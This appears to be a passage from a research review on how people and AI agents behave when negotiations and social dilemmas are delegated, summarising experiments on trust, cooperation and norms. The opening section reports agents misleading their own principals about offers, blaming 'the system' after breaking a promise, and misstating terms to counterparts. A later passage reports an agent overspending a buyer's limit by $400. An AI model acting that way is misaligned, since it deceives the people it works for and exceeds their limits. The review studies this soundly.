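Participants in all these studies gave their instructions and then left. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what happens when the principal remains available. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The games ranged from splitting $100 to dividing camping supplies. In each negotiation, the agents on both sides ran on the same model.

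In one condition, neither principal was present, and each agent's prompt contained its principal's private preferences. In the other, only one side's principal was present, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. That side's agent had to learn the preferences by asking, could consult the principal privately at any turn, and needed the principal's consent before closing a deal.

Two further versions separate the effect of the principal's presence from the effect of the principal's help. In one, the principal was passive and answered every question with a fixed phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". In the other, the principal talked to the agent normally before the negotiation and became passive once it began. The table shows how often an agent misled its own principal, for instance by misreporting an offer, and how often it gave the counterpart false information, invented urgency or went outside the permitted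 terms.

| Principal | Change in payout | Misled own principal | Misconduct towards counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | About 4% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | About 4% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The agent bargained harder when its principal was active, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9 and conceding in smaller steps. Payouts rose most in the two simplest games, by 36% in a sale and 26% in the division of $100. In both games, if the two sides reach a deal, one side's gain is the other's loss. Payouts did not change significantly in the two games where players could gain by trading items they valued differently. The principal's presence mainly helped the agent take a larger share, which in a social dilemma would correspond to seeking an advantage.

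Part of the gain may come from the principal's advice rather than its presence. The simulated principal was itself a capable model, in effect a second negotiator. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0% from working with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 1.7%. There was no gain with the passive principal, which gave no advice.

Misconduct is harder to explain this way, since it increased even with a passive principal. In one case, an agent told its passive principal that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". An agent with nobody to report to can't make a false report, so the 14.3% measures a risk that absent principals don't face rather than a change in honesty. The rise in misconduct towards counterparts is better evidence that a principal's presence changes behaviour. Most of this misconduct was inaccurate statements about the negotiation,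 such as exaggerating how much an offer had risen. Agents may have confused two conversations. Longer negotiations explain about a third of the rise.

Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its active principal in half of the negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Misleading either side brought no measurable increase in payouts, so people could not detect it from the deals alone.

Agents also changed the meaning of what principals told them. In 17% of negotiations with an active principal, compared with 3% without one, the agent presented a flexible wish to the counterpart as a fixed condition. One principal called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Presenting wishes as fixed conditions was only weakly correlated with higher payouts (0.08).

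An experiment in which principals write a prompt and leave is a reasonable test of agents that work unattended, as in Project Deal. It is less informative about assistants that check in with their users, which may bargain harder than the test suggests. A principal's right to approve the outcome protects her only if the agent describes the offer truthfully. Pan and colleagues used only simulated principals, so we don't know how agents behave with real people, who may be less consistent or harder to satisfy.

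Nobody seems to have run the same comparison in a prisoner's dilemma. A first experiment could give agents identical written instructions and add a passive principal to half of the games. If cooperation differed between the two halves, the principal's presence alone would be the likely cause.

### Which parts of an instruction last

Instructions about tone seem to last best. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes using AI agents in negotiation research because researchers can set their warmth and dominance and hold them steady, whereas people interpret the same instructions differently and adjust to their counterparts. The cowboy and grateful agents support this for tone. Tone may last because an agent rereads its own messages, so one that has written three messages as a cowboy sees that style again before writing the fourth.

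An instruction to be tough matters most when the agent decides whether to concede, and the model's own tendencies can work against it each time. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro much the same instructions as 216 human participants in a game of trading coloured chips. The models made cautious offers that left a lot to the other side, while people proposed trades that looked fairer but met with more refusals. With three types of chip, groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of people achieved similar shares of the possible gain (62% and 59%). Those models are now old, but if a newer one also tends to concede, an instruction to "negotiate hard" has to overcome that tendency at every offer.

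An agent has to follow an instruction about its opening offer for only one turn. Pan and colleagues found that agents with more ambitious opening offers tended to earn more (correlation 0.39). That may be why asking prices accounted for nearly all of the $6 that tough sellers gained in Project Deal, although tough sellers may also have had more valuable things to sell. A principal who wants a better price should probably name a high opening figure instead of relying on an adjective such as "tough".

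A limit has to hold until the last turn. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent bargained the price down from about $1,000 but then bought the phone for $900, which was $400 over the buyer's target. It put making a deal ahead of staying within the limit.

In a repeated dilemma, the instruction "open with cooperation" applies only to the first move, like an asking price in a negotiation, while "never defect first" also applies in later rounds, like a spending limit. An agent could follow the first instruction and still break the second in round nine. Researchers could detect this by reporting compliance separately for each round, and could test a remedy by repeating the principal's instruction before every move in half of the games.

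## Do people expect and accept selfish play from someone else's agent?

A principal who would gladly cooperate may still tell her agent to defect if she expects the other side to defect or thinks nobody will blame her. Several experiments have measured how people treat an agent that plays for somebody else and how they think it should behave. They show the expectations and reactions a principal has to consider when she writes an instruction, but they show only indirectly what she would ask for, because principals write instructions in hardly any of them.

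### Playing against someone else's ChatGPT

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 3,552 people. The experiment let ChatGPT decide for one of two players, and that player still kept the earnings. Of the participants, 2,905 played five games, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones.

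The games included a stag hunt, an ultimatum game, and a coordination game in which two players earn more if they name the same planet. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 8 and the cooperator earns 1. In the trust game, each player starts with 5 points. The sender either keeps all 5 or passes on 2, which the experimenters triple. The receiver can then return anything from 0 to 6.

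Dvorak and colleagues varied how ChatGPT came to be involved. In one condition, chance determined whether it took over for a player. In another, the player with access to it chose whether to delegate. In both, the counterpart made one decision for facing a person and another for facing ChatGPT. In a third condition, players could delegate secretly, so the counterpart made a single decision without knowing which they faced. The last column of the table shows those decisions, using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*.

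| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT | Not knowing which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the receiver | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| Points returned to a trusting sender | 2.55 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | 57% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% | 75% |
| Name the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | 70% |
| Ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | 4.69 |
| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 | 4.11 |

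People became less trusting and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, but not when they knew only that it might be. This is odd because they expected others to delegate, and others often did. Receivers in the trust game secretly delegated about half of their decisions to ChatGPT. If senders had weighed the chances of facing a human or ChatGPT in that proportion, about 68% would have trusted the receiver, but 72% did. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are unsure behave as if they were facing a human.

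The way the experimenters asked the questions may also have contributed. People who have to say what they would do against a person and then against ChatGPT may feel that the two answers should differ. Nobody in the secret condition had to answer both questions.

The caution was partly mistaken. Dvorak and colleagues had collected ChatGPT's decisions in advance, from a version released in January 2023, and it cooperated every time in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. It returned little in the trust game, however, so senders had some reason to hold back. Participants could not learn any of this because they received no feedback between games. Opinions may have changed since then. Anwar and Georgalos found high cooperation with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2, although their participants could talk to it and played many rounds.

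### A personality instead of a prompt

For half of the participants, Dvorak and colleagues adapted ChatGPT to the person it was playing for. These participants answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as "selfishness or altruism", "fairness or efficiency" and "chaos or boredom". The researchers had ChatGPT play each game once for each of the 128 possible sets of answers, after a sentence telling it to pretend to be a person with those preferences.

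The seven questions personalise the agent but don't let the principal write to it. Participants answered them before reading the rules of any game, so they could describe themselves as altruistic but could not ask the agent to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They also could not make the agent's move depend on what they expected the other side to do. A participant who considered herself altruistic but didn't want to be exploited therefore had no way to tell the agent both.

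Personalisation made no difference to how counterparts behaved. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated how well the agent represented the other person at 1.94 with the questions and 1.54 without them, so even the personalised agent scored below the midpoint. Counterparts might respond more to an instruction somebody had written for this particular game, especially if they could read it, but the experiment did not test this.

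Counterparts also played about as considerately when the other player had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT as when chance had made that choice. They seem to have reacted to ChatGPT itself rather than to the player's wish to use it.

### Do people expect less, or care less?

Participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on the same scale). Low expectations would explain why fewer of them trusted ChatGPT or cooperated with it, but can't explain why receivers returned 8% less when ChatGPT had made the sender's decision. A receiver decides how much to return after the sender has already trusted her, so the sender can no longer exploit her, and the money went to a person either way. Participants also said that equality mattered less to them when an AI decided for the other player.

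*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) measured this loss of concern more directly. In the experiment, 899 people chose repeatedly between a division of money that favoured themselves and one that was better for their partner. Each participant had only one kind of partner. People shared 30% of the time with a human partner, 24% of the time with a machine whose earnings went to another participant, and only 9% of the time with a machine whose earnings went to nobody.

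Most of the difference in how people treat humans and machines therefore comes from whether a person gets the money. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis of many such comparisons, found that people are considerably less generous and helpful towards artificial agents than towards other people. But von Schenk and colleagues found that 132 of the 160 experiments they reviewed never told participants what happened to the machine's earnings. When their own experiment withheld this information, people shared 14% of the time, about as often as when the machine kept the money. A counterpart who knows that the agent is earning for a real person should therefore treat it better than those studies suggest, though still somewhat worse than she would treat the person.

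### What counts as appropriate

People may also avoid asking an agent to play selfishly because they think others would disapprove. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, measured what people in Britain and the United States consider acceptable when a language model divides money for someone.

In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants read about a dictator game with £10 and rated each of the 11 possible splits, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earned an extra 50 pence if their rating of one randomly chosen split matched the most common rating in their group. The bonus gave them a reason to answer carefully and to report what they thought most people would say, which is essentially what a social norm is. About half of the participants rated splits made by a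 person, and the rest rated the same splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

Both groups rated an even split the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits less appropriate when the model made them, including every split that left the dictator with more than half. The table shows the average change in rating on a scale from −1 to 1, where neighbouring answers are two thirds of a point apart.

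| Amount given | Change in rating when a model decides |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| £10 | +0.07 (could be chance) |

Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that people hold models to a stricter standard when the models are ungenerous. But the even split lost almost as much approval as giving £4 and about twice as much as giving nothing, so part of the drop looks like disapproval of leaving such a decision to a machine at all. A principal who has already decided to delegate needs to know how the options compare with one another. Compared with an even split, keeping everything looks about 0.1 points less bad when a model does it, and giving everything away looks almost 0.3 points better. Giving nothing may have lost little approval only because people already rate it very low, which leaves little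 room for it to fall.

A model of norms that the researchers cite helps to show what their result leaves open. In this model, a person who gives c pounds, less than the norm of c*, receives a satisfaction of

u = x − γ(c − c*)²,

where x is the money she keeps and γ measures how much she cares about following the norm. With £10 to divide and a norm of £5, she does best by giving 5 − 1/(2γ) pounds. If γ is 0.25, she gives £3. If delegating made her feel half as bound by the norm, γ would be 0.125 and she would have her agent give £1. Niszczota and Antoniou found that c* is the same for models and people, but they did not measure γ. People can agree on what is right and still feel less obliged to ask an agent for it.

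In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Their ratings did not differ between a person who rejects an offer and a model that rejects it on a person's behalf. A person can therefore tell a model to reject unfair offers without expecting more disapproval than if she rejected them herself.

Participants found it no more acceptable to reject low offers from the model than low offers from a person, but they found it more acceptable to reject offers of more than half when the model made them. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such offers seem unfair to the person the model is working for. That is hard to reconcile with the game, because rejecting an offer of 8 out of 10 takes away the 2 that person would have kept. Perhaps people assume that the model has made a mistake, or suspect a trick.

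In both experiments, participants knew that a person had delegated the decision but not what instructions she had given, so we don't know whether they would blame her more for writing "keep everything" than for writing nothing and letting the model keep everything. The experiments also did not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where many people may find it acceptable to defect in self-defence.

### Exploiting an agent that cooperates

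*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a principal's efforts to convince counterparts that her agent will cooperate could backfire, although they would solve the problem if counterparts defected only because they distrusted agents. In a laboratory experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain, people played prisoner's dilemmas against either other people or artificial agents acting on behalf of people. The researchers also recorded what each player expected the partner to do. This separated players who defected because they expected defection from those who expected cooperation and defected anyway, which the researchers call exploiting the partner.

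In one-round games, people cooperated as often with artificial agents as with other people. They cooperated less with the agents when the game lasted a known number of rounds. Players who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to exploit an agent than a person, even though the agent was acting for a person.

The single-round result differs from the drop of seven percentage points that Dvorak and colleagues found online. A laboratory experiment usually has far fewer participants than an online one and could easily miss a difference of that size. Some of the online drop may also have come from asking people about both kinds of partner side by side.

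Earlier work had found the same kind of exploitation. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy and coauthors, 2021) reported nine experiments in which people trusted AI partners but cooperated less with them than with humans. In a 2025 study by Deroy and other researchers, Americans also cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, but Japanese participants treated both alike.

Not everyone exploits a cooperative partner. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, nearly half of the participants expected cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated themselves, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. Only 10–20% expected cooperation and defected, so between one in six and three in ten of those who expected cooperation exploited it. Calling the partner an AI did not make mutual cooperation less common.

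Someone who expects others to exploit their agent might do better to instruct it to be fair than to be cooperative. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 Chinese students play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging short messages with a new partner each round. Some students played with each other, and others played with GPT-4 agents prompted to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents considered both sides' interests but slightly favored their own. Students cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other students, but significantly less with the cooperative agents, which almost always cooperated.

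The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, mostly to avoid being exploited or ending up with less than their partner. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to this because it resembles how people behave. But the researchers wrote the prompts, and the agents were not playing on anyone's behalf. Partners also changed every round, so students could not have been rewarding a particular agent for being fair. They could judge an agent only by the messages and their experience with earlier agents of the same type.

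### From expecting defection to requesting it

These findings give a principal with cooperative preferences a reason to ask for defection. Suppose she is playing the prisoner's dilemma used by Dvorak and colleagues. Defecting against a cooperator would bother her as much as losing 5 points, but defecting against a defector wouldn't bother her at all. If the counterpart cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns her 1 + 4p points on average. Defecting earns her 3 + 5p, but her guilt offsets 5p of that, so defecting is worth 3 points to her whatever p is. She therefore prefers to cooperate only if p is above 1/2.

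If she plays in person, she can expect 56% of counterparts to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 3.24 to her, so she cooperates. If counterparts know that an agent is playing, she can expect 49% to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 2.96, so she tells her agent to defect. She cares about her counterpart as much as before, but a researcher who saw only her instruction would probably conclude that delegation had made her selfish.

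The effect would be small at first, because only people whose tipping point lies between 49% and 56% would change their request. It could grow if both sides use agents and each foresees the other's reasoning. Suppose requests for cooperation fall by half a percentage point for every point that expected cooperation falls. An initial 7-point drop in expectations then lowers requests by 3.5 points. Once people foresee that, expectations fall by another 3.5 points and requests by another 1.75, and so on. In the end, expectations are 14 points lower and requests are 7 points lower.

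This reasoning applies to the three games in which Terrucha and Köbis found less cooperation through agents, but not to their dictator game. It also assumes that principals foresee how counterparts will react, and there is little evidence that they do. Participants in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues delegated 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when the counterpart would know. They may have expected counterparts to react worse if they knew about the agent, or they may have been slightly embarrassed to use one. The mistaken beliefs reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* do show that people have low expectations of agents in general.

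There is better evidence that people who expect others to cooperate tend to cooperate more themselves. Wang and colleagues paid students to estimate how often the other students in their condition had cooperated, and these estimates predicted a student's own cooperation better than any other answer in the survey. But the students gave their estimates after the last round, so some may have been justifying their own choices.

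No study seems to have measured together what a principal expects of her counterpart, what instructions she writes, and what her agent then does. Research on negotiation comes closest. In three studies, Mell, Lucas and colleagues examined how experience of negotiating changes the tactics people endorse, including those they would want a representative to use. The Psychologist reports that people became more willing to use deception after bargaining with a tough agent and less willing after bargaining with a fair one, although neither agent had deceived them. Whether the agent was pleasant or rude made no difference. However, participants only stated their intentions in a questionnaire, and deception in a negotiation differs from defection in a social dilemma. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* also reports that personal experience influences how people program a self-driving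 car, and in that case the car carries out their decisions.

Researchers could use a prisoner's dilemma to test whether people ask their agents to defect because they expect counterparts to cooperate less with an agent. Every principal would write a prompt, and the experimenters would truthfully tell half of them that the counterpart will know an agent is playing, and the other half that the counterpart won't. If the first group expected less cooperation and asked for defection more often, the counterpart's expected reaction would be the cause, since both groups delegate in the same way. The experiment would need about 800 principals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points, and about four times as many if principals' requests shifted only half as much as counterparts' choices did.
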